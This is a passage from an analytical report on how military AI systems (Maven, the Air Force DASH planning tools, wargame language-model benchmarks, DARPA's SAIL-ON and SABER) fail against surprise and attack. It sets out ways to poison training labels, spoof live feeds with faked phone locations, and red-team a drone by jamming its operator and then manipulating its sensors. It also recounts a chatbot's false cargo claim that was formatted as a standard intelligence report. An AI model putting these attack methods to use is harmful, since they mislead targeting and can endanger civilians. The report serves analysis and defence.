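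There is no evidence that Iran caused the mistake or used the school to mislead American software. The building's use had changed years earlier, and it looked like a school. Minab therefore should not be counted as a case of deception, unlike the cardboard box and the striped trucks, but it shows that a detector can work perfectly and still be part of a system that attacks the wrong place.

It also shows why old records become dangerous when a campaign is large. Suppose that 1% of the sites in a database change their use each year and that nobody updates the entries. After nine years,

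1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%

of the entries would be wrong. A staff that struck ten such sites a week might have time to look at each one again. At several hundred a day, it needs either many more people or software that compares each record with recent images. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, and so do not get them.

### Corrupting the data

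An enemy could try to cause such errors deliberately by corrupting the data to change what the system learned, what a feed shows, or what a database contains. This differs from using a decoy, which puts a false object in front of a working camera.

Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label its training images, and Manson told The Wire China that some of them became fed up and scrawled expletives on the images. A reviewer can easily spot this, but plausible errors would be much harder to find, for example if someone consistently labelled one type of missile truck as a civilian lorry. The resulting detector could score well on every other vehicle and, if the test labels contained the same error, on that truck too. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a labelling contract worth $700 million, so it depends on the care and honesty of a large workforce.

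An enemy can deceive Maven more easily through its live feeds. Maven can use phone locations and social media posts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. An enemy can fake either without breaking into an American network, and could make an empty building look like a headquarters by sending a few phones there. As with Raven Sentry, requiring several signs to agree would limit the damage.

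No published account of the Iran campaign shows that Iran corrupted Maven's data in any of these ways. Spahr's prediction that adversaries would learn to corrupt the inputs of systems like Raven Sentry is still a warning, as is Feldstein's view that design flaws can have outsized effects when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence. Investigators could mistake ordinary drift in a model's accuracy for sabotage, or make the reverse mistake. If the entry for Minab really stayed wrong for about nine years without tampering, an intruder who altered a similar entry could hope that investigators would blame neglect.

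The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has begun to set common standards for the models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported the launch of a pilot scheme to accredit them, and MeriTalk describes its criteria as accuracy, reliability and compliance with security rules. Such a scheme could reject a detector trained on bad labels, provided that the testers used accurate ones. It would not correct the target records, so an accredited model could be used alongside an entry that still lists a school as a military building.

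## AI planning tools in Air Force experiments and wargames

Maven's software mainly finds possible targets and matches weapons to them. The Air Force has also tested tools that draft whole courses of action, and in January 2026 it reported that the best of them produced workable plans about twice as often as military professionals did. The published accounts of those tests mention no opponent who tried to defeat the plans. Other researchers have examined language models as planners, enemies and umpires in wargames, and their results show that it is hard to test a plan against surprise.

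### Weapons for targets in eight seconds

The Air Force calls its series of tests the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force's model divides command into 52 choices, and each sprint works on one small part. The second sprint, DASH 2, took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Its task was to choose the best available weapon system for destroying an already identified target.

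The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes how developers from six companies and one military team watched crews work without machine help, then designed tools for them and kept adjusting the tools, all within two weeks. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality.

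The tools answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. They were about as accurate as people, which is a good result for two-week-old software. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

The tools produce more options than an officer can quickly review. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be wrong. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read all 300, far longer than a crew takes to write a few of its own. A useful tool has to rank its options and show only the best, so testers should score the options it shows.

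Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the series, gave different numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* describes this as "roughly 400 times faster", which is the ratio of options per second. By total time, the algorithm was about 120 times faster. Neither number matches the official factor of 30, and the Air Force has not explained how it calculated that figure.

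### An infrared weapon under a cloudy sky

General Claude also warned that the software's options were not always viable. In his example, it chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy. According to Militarnyi, he described such errors as subtle, unlike an absurd one such as sending tanks on an air mission. A reviewer would catch the infrared error only if he knew the forecast and how the sensor works, and thought to connect the two.

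These errors came from DASH 2. Both publications link the general's remarks to that sprint, and he made them while DASH 3 was still under way. The errors therefore do not contradict the high score the Air Force later reported for DASH 3, which had a different task.

But DASH 3 did not show that developers had corrected the weakness either. Henley reports in the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A closed airfield tests whether a planner can send aircraft somewhere else, but not whether it recognizes that clouds affect infrared sensors.

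Claude explained that developers have to include all the right factors and that two weeks was too short to do this. A hand-written rule that left out the weather would have caused the same error. The companies are anonymous and the accounts do not describe how their tools work, so outsiders cannot tell how much a learned model contributed.

An enemy could exploit this mistake, although no enemy helped cause it. An opponent that moved only under cloud could face unsound plans every time, even if cloudy days were rare in the tests.

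### What the 97% and the 48% compare

DASH 3, held in September 2025, set a harder task. Seven teams again supplied tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used them to draft complete courses of action. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, gave the example of a bomber that can approach a target from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences.

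The tools could produce a plan in under a minute, while human planners typically took about 19 minutes. Of the human planners' options, 48% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs that a model presents as fact.

He added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had an hour and were under constant pressure. Beforehand, they had to absorb about 20 pages of documents,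 including tables of missiles and jammers and their chances of success. They often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

The tools received the same documents, but the company with the best tool had put all the data into a uniform format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The comparison was therefore between well-prepared software and overloaded people. This is realistic, because a war will bring staffs problems they have not trained for, but it does not show how the tool would compare with experienced planners in their own field.

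The Air Force also compared its best tool with people in general. Selecting the best of several results makes that tool look somewhat better than it is. If all seven tools were equally good, each was right 90% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, a single tool would have an 18% chance of getting at least 29 right (97%). If the tools' results were independent, the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 76%. Luck of this kind cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 48% and 97%, but a buyer should expect less than 97% from a typical tool.

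It matters more who judged the plans, and how. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them. Neither account says who the judges were, what criteria they used, how many plans there were, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. An expert can tell from reading a plan that an aircraft would run out of fuel, but will find it much harder to foresee how an inventive enemy would counter the plan, especially if the expert and the software share the same assumptions about that enemy.

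Nor does either account describe a free-playing opponent. DASH 3 used a simulated combat scenario, which presumably contained enemy forces, but there is no sign that anyone commanded them and tried to win. The published figures therefore measure planning speed and validity, not robustness to surprise. A simple formula separates the two. Let v be the share of plans that are valid, u the chance that the enemy does something the plan did not anticipate, s the chance that a valid plan succeeds against the expected enemy, and t its chance against the surprise. The probability of success is then

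v · [(1 − u) · s + u · t]

DASH 3 measured v. If its figures are right, the software's plans would still be better than the human plans unless the bracketed term was less than half as large for the software's plans as for the human ones. This could happen if the software's plans followed a pattern that an enemy learned to recognise, but no one has shown that they do.

Speed may also help against surprise. A crew that can replan in one minute recovers sooner than one that needs 19, provided that the software can represent what has happened. If the software's list of threats doesn't include paragliders, all of its plans will ignore them, no matter how many it generates or how quickly.

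The later sprints have focused on connecting tools and services. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment in which several tools worked together. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, presents this as a way to decide faster than any adversary. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was unfinished but that early trends again showed faster decisions. Another sprint followed in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes an officer from a Space Force aggressor squadron, a unit that plays the enemy in training, on how well the joint team had worked together. He did not talk about attacking the team's plans.

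### Language models in planning tests

Ohlund's remarks about hallucination suggest that some DASH tools used language models. Academic researchers who test such models disclose much more about their methods, but they too use fixed questions instead of a live opponent.

The questions in *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) come from a Chinese wargaming platform with records of more than 400,000 battles. Tens of thousands of people and over 1,000 AI programs fought these battles, so the records contain the moves of opponents who were trying to win. The benchmark has 424 questions on understanding the situation, 420 on judging an opponent's attitude to risk and reward, and 364 on choosing a policy, including deceptive tactics. About 150 volunteers, from beginners to national-level players and military instructors, provided a human baseline.

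The table gives results from the first part, in which models had to interpret the battlefield and choose among set answers. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Participant | Overall | Positions of units relative to each other | Analysis of the whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 79.9 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Doubao-v1 | 58.2 | 71.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 44.0 | 43.7 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4V | 27.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
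| Qwen-VL-Plus | 26.4 | 14.7 | 8.3 |

The best model came fairly close to people at working out where units stood, but it failed at working out what their positions meant. Blue's staff in Millennium Challenge had a similar weakness, since they had the facts on file but no one to put them together. However, the last column may rest on only 24 questions, because all four models' scores there are multiples of 1/24. If so, GLM-4V beat Doubao-v1 by two answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

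A test with set answers is also of limited use for studying surprise. The correct answer is always on the list, so the test cannot include a tactic its writers did not think of.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real wars since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. It scored the models' decisions on choice of targets, use of resources, timing and preservation of their own forces. In just over half of the scenarios, one side outnumbers the other by more than three to one. These scenarios are relevant here because the weaker side in such a war has the strongest reason to avoid a conventional fight.

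Decision quality collapsed in complex terrain and where the forces were very unequal. It also fell sharply when the researchers withheld 20% to 80% of the information, in steps, and when they compressed the models to fit on small computers in the field. Small models broke the laws of war in nearly 70% of the cases that tested compliance, while the leading commercial models mostly complied. Models committed fewer violations when they were asked to set out their reasoning before deciding.

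Li and colleagues also gave the models contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. This is the closest either benchmark comes to testing enemy deception, but the researchers wrote the contradictions in advance and did not adapt them to the models' answers. Some models may also have memorised the history behind a scenario. The researchers discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their more rigorous check worked only on open models, so the commercial models' advantage could partly reflect memorisation.

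### A language model as the enemy

Language models could also play Red. In an early study of models as players, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the models' choices in a wargame with those of human experts. This comparison is an awkward test of whether a model can produce surprises, because a model that matched the experts perfectly would never do anything they had not thought of.

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, see some promise in the models' unpredictability. They argue that real adversaries do not always behave logically and that a language model can create unforeseen scenarios for training, but they did not test this. They did find that Microsoft's Copilot gave different answers to the same questions on different days, though such variety does not by itself make a tactic effective.

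A language model playing Red can be useful without inventing new tactics. Its training data presumably covers couriers, tunnels and decoys, so it could suggest them to a staff that had forgotten them. It is less likely to help if Blue's planner is a copy of the same model, because both would have the same blind spots.

Showing that a model had produced an unforeseen tactic would require Blue's planners to list, before the game, every method they expected. Someone would then have to compare the model's moves with that list and judge whether any new ones could work. Neither benchmark did this in the results described above.

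Deciding which moves could work is the hardest step. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 moves, of which 20 are both new and workable. An umpire accepts 18 of these but mistakenly accepts 10% of the other 980. Fewer than one in six of the 116 accepted moves is then both new and workable. A physical trial can settle some cases easily, as the Marines did with their cardboard box, but nobody can test an attack on a fleet this way.

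The umpire can also change the result of a whole game, as has happened in scripted wargames. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, cites wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin's view that the umpire is "the dominant player". Epstein measured how steady AI umpires are, using 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players followed a fixed script, so the games did not test their creativity.

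Each player stated the odds that an action would succeed, the umpire turned these into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Without modifiers, a target D gives a chance of success of

(21 − D) / 20

so a target of 7 means 70%. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the way of setting the target. In the rigid method it came from a rulebook. In the semi-rigid method an AI model could adjust the rulebook's number, and in the free method the model chose the target by itself. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as umpires and then judged everything again.

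On the second run, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method, and 14 to 16% under the free method. The models' judgements changed more often than the outcomes did, because a new target changes the outcome only for some rolls. For example, if the target rises from 7 to 10, the outcome changes only when the roll is 7, 8 or 9, which happens 15% of the time. So when 15% of outcomes change, the target has moved by about three points on average, which shifts the odds by 15 percentage points.

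Such changes are more likely to affect a conclusion that depends on several rulings. If each ruling had an independent 15% chance of changing, five rulings would all stay the same only 44% of the time. With a 5% chance, they would all stay the same 77% of the time. Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because many of the changes cancelled out.

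The more consistent umpiring methods are the least suitable for an unforeseen tactic. A rulebook doesn't cover a tactic its writers never imagined, so the umpire must forbid it, treat it as something more familiar, or judge it freely. Epstein measured consistency rather than correctness, and he studied games rather than real battles. Still, his results suggest that an AI umpire would be least consistent on unforeseen tactics, which matter most here. Having the AI make each ruling several times and giving the doubtful ones to human experts would help, though the experts can disagree too.

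### How a chatbot's mistake became an intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the claim came from a chatbot. The story relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and the other press accounts repeat CNN's reporting.

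According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst in Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying material, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

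The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. Many readers would have doubted the same answer in a chat window, where it would obviously have come from a machine. Writing such a report once took enough work that the format was some evidence that a person had gone through the sources. A language model can now produce the same format from any text in seconds.

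Suppose 90% of standard reports used to be right. If a fifth of them now come from unchecked chatbot answers, and half of those are right, the overall share falls to 82%. Commanders who have not noticed the change will still treat every report as 90% likely to be right. Labeling the chatbot's reports would let readers treat those as 50% likely to be right and the others as 90%, and know which to check first.

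Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an adversary planted false information. The analyst was partly to blame for passing the answer on without discovering the mistake, and so was the organisation. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, officials told CNN that analysts were under pressure to publish faster because of the rapid adoption of AI, and one source described similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. Schuler adds that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces. An enemy could exploit the same weakness by putting a false manifest where a chatbot would find it.

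CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and the strike on the school at Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

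### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a general argument that applies here. They treat AI as a machine for prediction, meaning that it fills in missing information from the information at hand. A decision also needs judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. As prediction becomes easier, armed forces will use more of it. The good data and sound judgement it depends on then become more valuable, and an enemy has more reason to attack the data.

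The ship shows how the two fit together. Let p be the probability that it carries nuclear components, B the benefit of seizing them, and K the cost of boarding an innocent Chinese ship. Boarding makes sense only if p · B is greater than (1 − p) · K, which means

p > K / (B + K)

If a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a correct decision would do good, commanders need to be more than 90% sure they are right. A chatbot can estimate that probability, but someone has to decide how bad a clash with China would be. The worse it would be, the more it is worth spending an hour to check where the estimate came from. The officials who stopped the operation did check, though very late.

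Human planners err too. In DASH 3, more than half of the human options failed. People also made the serious mistakes in Millennium Challenge and on the Gaza border, despite having plenty of information. These failures are compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that judgement becomes more valuable, because that can be true even if a particular staff doesn't have enough of it.

General Claude expects that, for the foreseeable future, a human will have to confirm that plans are viable. But in DASH 3, operators working on unfamiliar problems produced viable plans less than half the time, and the same people might not recognise a bad plan from a machine. Checking is usually easier than planning, though, and Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. The Air Force could measure how well crews check plans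 by planting subtle errors in the tools' output, such as an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and counting how many the crews catch. It could then give the approved plans to a red team that is free to defeat them.

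## Two American programmes that test for the unforeseen: SAIL-ON and SABER

Most published tests of military AI measure a system in situations that its builders expected. DARPA has funded two programmes that try to test systems in situations their builders did not expect. In SAIL-ON, announced in 2019, testers changed the rules of games and simulations without warning the software's developers. In SABER, which opened to bidders in March 2025, a red team is to attack a driverless ground vehicle and a drone in the field.

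### What counts as novel

SAIL-ON stands for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. The programme tests agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, report that DARPA's call for proposals counted a situation as novel if it contradicted an agent's assumptions about its environment, whether stated or not. An event can therefore be new to one agent and familiar to another. The definition covers both unmodelled tactics and unintended changes, such as a broken sensor.

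Some changes break an assumption without affecting the right strategy. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them. If the testers change only Boardwalk from dark blue to lime green, its owner can build there at once, because no other property is that colour. If they change both Boardwalk and Park Place to lime green, the board looks even less familiar, but the right strategy stays the same.

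DARPA wanted agents that could detect a change, characterise it and accommodate it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by Navy researchers, illustrates these tasks with a simulated mission. An agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store guarded by surface-to-air missile launchers. It does this reliably until the testers increase the missiles' range. To recover, it has to detect that the loss of a jet contradicts its assumptions, work out that the missiles fly farther (and not, say, that the enemy has added a launcher), and choose a new route. The agent in the paper fails at the first task and keeps sending aircraft, which the enemy shoots down.

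SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels. Chadwick and colleagues found examples of all eight for the fighter mission.

| Level | What is new | Example in the fighter mission |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | A town or embassy near the target |
| Agents | The abilities of friend or enemy | Missiles with a longer range |
| Actions | What another side can do | A launcher that moves, or turns out to be a decoy |
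| Relations | Fixed links between things | A launcher placed close to a site the jet must not hit |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | A compromised sensor that sends false data |
| Rules | Limits that apply to everyone | Set hours for combat |
| Goals | What another side wants | Launchers that hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Changes that no one's decision directly causes | An enemy fighter that appears halfway through |

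The scheme could cover most of the tactics in earlier sections. Striped trucks would belong under agents and Hamas's paragliders under actions. But it is much easier to classify a tactic afterwards than to think of it beforehand. Chadwick and colleagues also concede that some novelties fit several levels and that such a simple mission offers few meaningful examples of the last three. They use an enemy fighter as an example of an event, which is odd because somebody presumably decided to send it.

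The paper's main result is that the scheme can be applied to a military scenario. It gives no scores for agents in the fighter mission. The researchers cite a real campaign, NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, in which heavier air defences than expected forced allied aircraft to fly higher, where they had trouble finding targets. NATO also had not expected the Serbs to limit their radar emissions.

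### Monopoly with hidden changes

DARPA divided the contractors into teams that invented novelties and teams that built agents, as *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains. For Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas describe a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and a generator that the testers hid from the agents' builders. An agent first played some ordinary games, then the testers introduced a novelty and kept it for the rest of the series. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and its builders could not take it away for retraining.

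Even a small change to Monopoly, such as rolling three dice instead of two, could have large effects. A player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll with two dice, but no chance with three, because the lowest possible roll is three. Owning both properties is therefore worth less, and an agent that keeps paying the old price for them will overpay.

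*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent evaluation of its agent. In each series, the agent played 100 games against three simple hand-written players, so an agent no better than its opponents would win about 25% of the time. In the table, class novelties add new kinds of object or action, attribute novelties change values such as rents, and representation novelties rearrange the board. A detection counts only if the agent had raised no false alarm earlier in the series.

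| Novelty | Series in which the agent detected it | Games it won | Games the best competitor won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
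| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent still performed well in most categories, and some changes seem to have helped it. But against hard class novelties, it did little better than its simple opponents would have done in its place.

The agent could often cope with a change without detecting it. It detected only 32% of the hard representation novelties but won 82% of the games that contained them. This was probably because it looks one move ahead and calculates the value of each position from the current rents, owners and dice. If the testers rearrange the board, the calculation uses the new layout whether or not the agent has reported a change.

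This success owes little to machine learning. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose not to train a large neural network in advance because they did not know which novelties it would face. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, two of the three teams evaluated on their simulator did not use reinforcement learning. The results support reading values from the current situation, where possible, more than they support the robustness of learned models. A Monopoly program can read the new rent from the game, but a detector has no similar record of the Marine inside the cardboard box.

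### A designer's list and an enemy's choice

The best agent won an average of 69.6% of its games across the nine novelty categories, only seven percentage points fewer than without novelty. An opponent who could choose the category would always pick the hard class novelties, against which the agent won 28.9% of its games. The worst single novelty in that category presumably lowered the win rate further, but the published figures do not give results for individual novelties.

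The testers wanted to compare the teams fairly, so they did not tailor novelties to one agent's weaknesses, as an enemy would. The three opponents in the Monopoly tests followed fixed strategies, so they could not take advantage of an agent that had not yet adapted. Each novelty also stayed in place for the rest of the series, which gave the agent time to learn, whereas Hamas needed its surprise to work on only one morning.

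The way designers generate novelties can also restrict which ones appear. Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the missile's range at random, and for the hard level they suggest a normal distribution with a mean of 60 kilometres and a standard deviation of 3 kilometres. This would produce a range above 69 kilometres only about once in 740 draws, whereas an enemy with an 80-kilometre missile will use it whenever he chooses.

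Enemies, however, have to pay for their tactics and keep their own forces working, while a test designer can add three dice or a compromised sensor by editing a file. An agent that fails on a list of such changes may never meet anything as bad in war. Passing is still weaker evidence than failing, because the enemy will look for something that is not on the list.

Kejriwal and Thomas add that the tests depend on good faith. The teams building the agents had to promise that their agents would not detect a novelty from accidental clues in the software. The testers also released some novelties after each evaluation to help the teams prepare for the next, so later scores may partly reflect familiarity with the testers' habits.

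### Newer models on unfamiliar tasks

These Monopoly agents are several years old, and general-purpose models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks. The strongest sign is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose players have to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored 0.50% at launch in March. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects models to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers, so the standard figure is the fairer comparison.

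This is a remarkable six-month gain in much the same ability that SAIL-ON was meant to develop. But the games have no opponent to change the rules once the player has learned them, and their designers want them to be solvable. The player also knows from the start that the rules are unknown, so the games don't test whether it would notice that familiar rules no longer apply.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested for this problem in seven language-model agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. The researchers took a successful solution, identified an assumption it relied on (for example, that the agent could save files in a certain folder), and made that assumption false without telling the agent. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 78.6% to 29.4%. Across all three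 sets, the drops ranged from 9 to 49 percentage points.

They also tried telling the agents what had changed, without advising them what to do. The share of the lost performance that this restores is

(P_told − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

where each P is a success rate. If an agent falls from 90% to 60% and recovers to 80% when told, the share is two-thirds, so most of its trouble lay in finding out what had changed. Singh and colleagues report that telling the agents recovered a substantial part of the loss. Many agents had come across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. The weaker ones tended to repeat an approach that had already failed, much like the agent that kept sending jets.

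Each change targets something that a successful solution depends on, so this method resembles an enemy's choices more closely than a general list does. But it discards any change that GPT-5.5 cannot overcome at least once in several attempts, and an enemy would keep those changes. The filter may also make GPT-5.5 look better than it should in comparison with the other models.

### SABER's red team

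SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) starts from the premise, set out in DARPA's *SABER*, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers have known since 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate the model, but nobody has demonstrated such attacks under operational conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, looked for defences against such attacks. SABER is meant to find out which attacks an armed force needs to worry about.

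*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's presentation to potential bidders (Bastian, 2025), sets out the hypothesis that a red team which combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods can assess a battlefield system more effectively than a team without them. Physical methods include camouflage and decoys, while adversarial AI covers attacks computed against a model, such as the vehicle patterns tested in laboratories. Cyber methods might give the team access to a database, and electronic warfare can jam or alter a signal.

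Combining these methods can achieve what none of them would alone. In Bastian's outline for the drone, the red team uses electronic warfare to cut off the human operator, which leaves the AI in control, and then manipulates what the drone's sensors receive. A test of the detector alone would not reveal this weakness. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model. His slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the place where developers collect training data to the feed that reaches the finished model.

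The hypothesis will probably be confirmed, since a team with more tools rarely does worse. It would be more useful to know how much each added method contributes and what resources it requires. The published plan compares the red team with its own first attempt, not with a separate team that lacks the new methods, so practice could account for some of any improvement.

### Two vehicles and a formula

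In SABER's first exercise, the red team will attack a driverless off-road vehicle that may carry cameras, thermal sensors, radar, laser scanners and satellite navigation. The team succeeds if it lowers the vehicle's average speed. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder calls the vehicle RACER, the name of the agency's off-road driving programme, and DARPA's reply does not correct this. DARPA has described RACER's eighth and final experiment, at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. In SABER's second exercise, the red team will attack a small rotary-wing drone whose AI lets it complete a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming has cut off its operator.

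The schedule covers 24 months, with four for preparation, nine for each vehicle and the rest for writing up the lessons. In each nine-month exercise, the team holds experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and each experiment lasts at least a week. DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness by

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

Here P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time needed to produce the attack and C is its cost, both scaled for comparison. The weights θ add up to one. The first experiment sets a baseline for R, which the team should exceed by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three.

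Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that a computed attack slows the vehicle from 10 metres per second to 6, with T at 0.5 and C at 0.4. R is then 2. A cardboard obstacle that slows the vehicle only to 8, with T and C both at 0.05, gives an R of 3.3. A strength of the formula is that it gives higher scores to the quick, low-cost tricks an enemy is most likely to try. But the team could also reach the 40% target by nearly halving the time and cost of the computed attack, without slowing the vehicle below 6 metres per second, so anyone deciding whether to buy the vehicle would want to see P by itself.

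The slides list the mission failure rate as the measure of the drone's performance under attack. Taken literally, this would make R fall as the attacks improved, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.

The red team will work with different amounts of information, from full access to the model to almost none, which should help show how much an enemy would have to know. The team can also learn from one assessment to the next. However, its attacks have to work through the AI, so a ditch that stopped the vehicle without misleading its software presumably would not count. DARPA also excluded generative models, so SABER will not examine the language model in Maven or any language-model planner in the Air Force's tests.

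### No published results yet

DARPA and its contractors appear to have published no results from SABER by December 2026. The agency had planned to start the programme in November 2025, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract only in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

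If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first three experiments on the ground vehicle would have been due by the end of November. Even if they took place on time, the public may not see the results, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The lack of published results is therefore not evidence of whether the vehicle resisted the attacks.

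### The cost of three remedies

An armed force that expects surprises can have its software pass unfamiliar cases to a person, keep a red team looking for weaknesses, or retrain its models quickly once a new tactic appears. SAIL-ON and SABER help to show the trade-offs of each option.

The software must detect that something is unfamiliar before it can hand over to a person. The best Monopoly agent detected this in 32% to 90% of series, depending on the category. As an invented example, suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 objects a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and flags 75 of the unfamiliar objects and 5% of the ordinary ones. An analyst then has 570 objects to check, which takes almost five hours at 30 seconds each, and the system still misses 25 unfamiliar ones. An enemy can add to the workload by leaving harmless but unfamiliar objects for the system to flag.

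Caution has a price even when no person has to check anything. In the scoring rules of Chadwick and colleagues, the agent gets 1 point for destroying the ammunition store without losing a jet, 0 for failing, and 0.5 for turning back safely. If w is its chance of success, it should attack only when

w > 0.5

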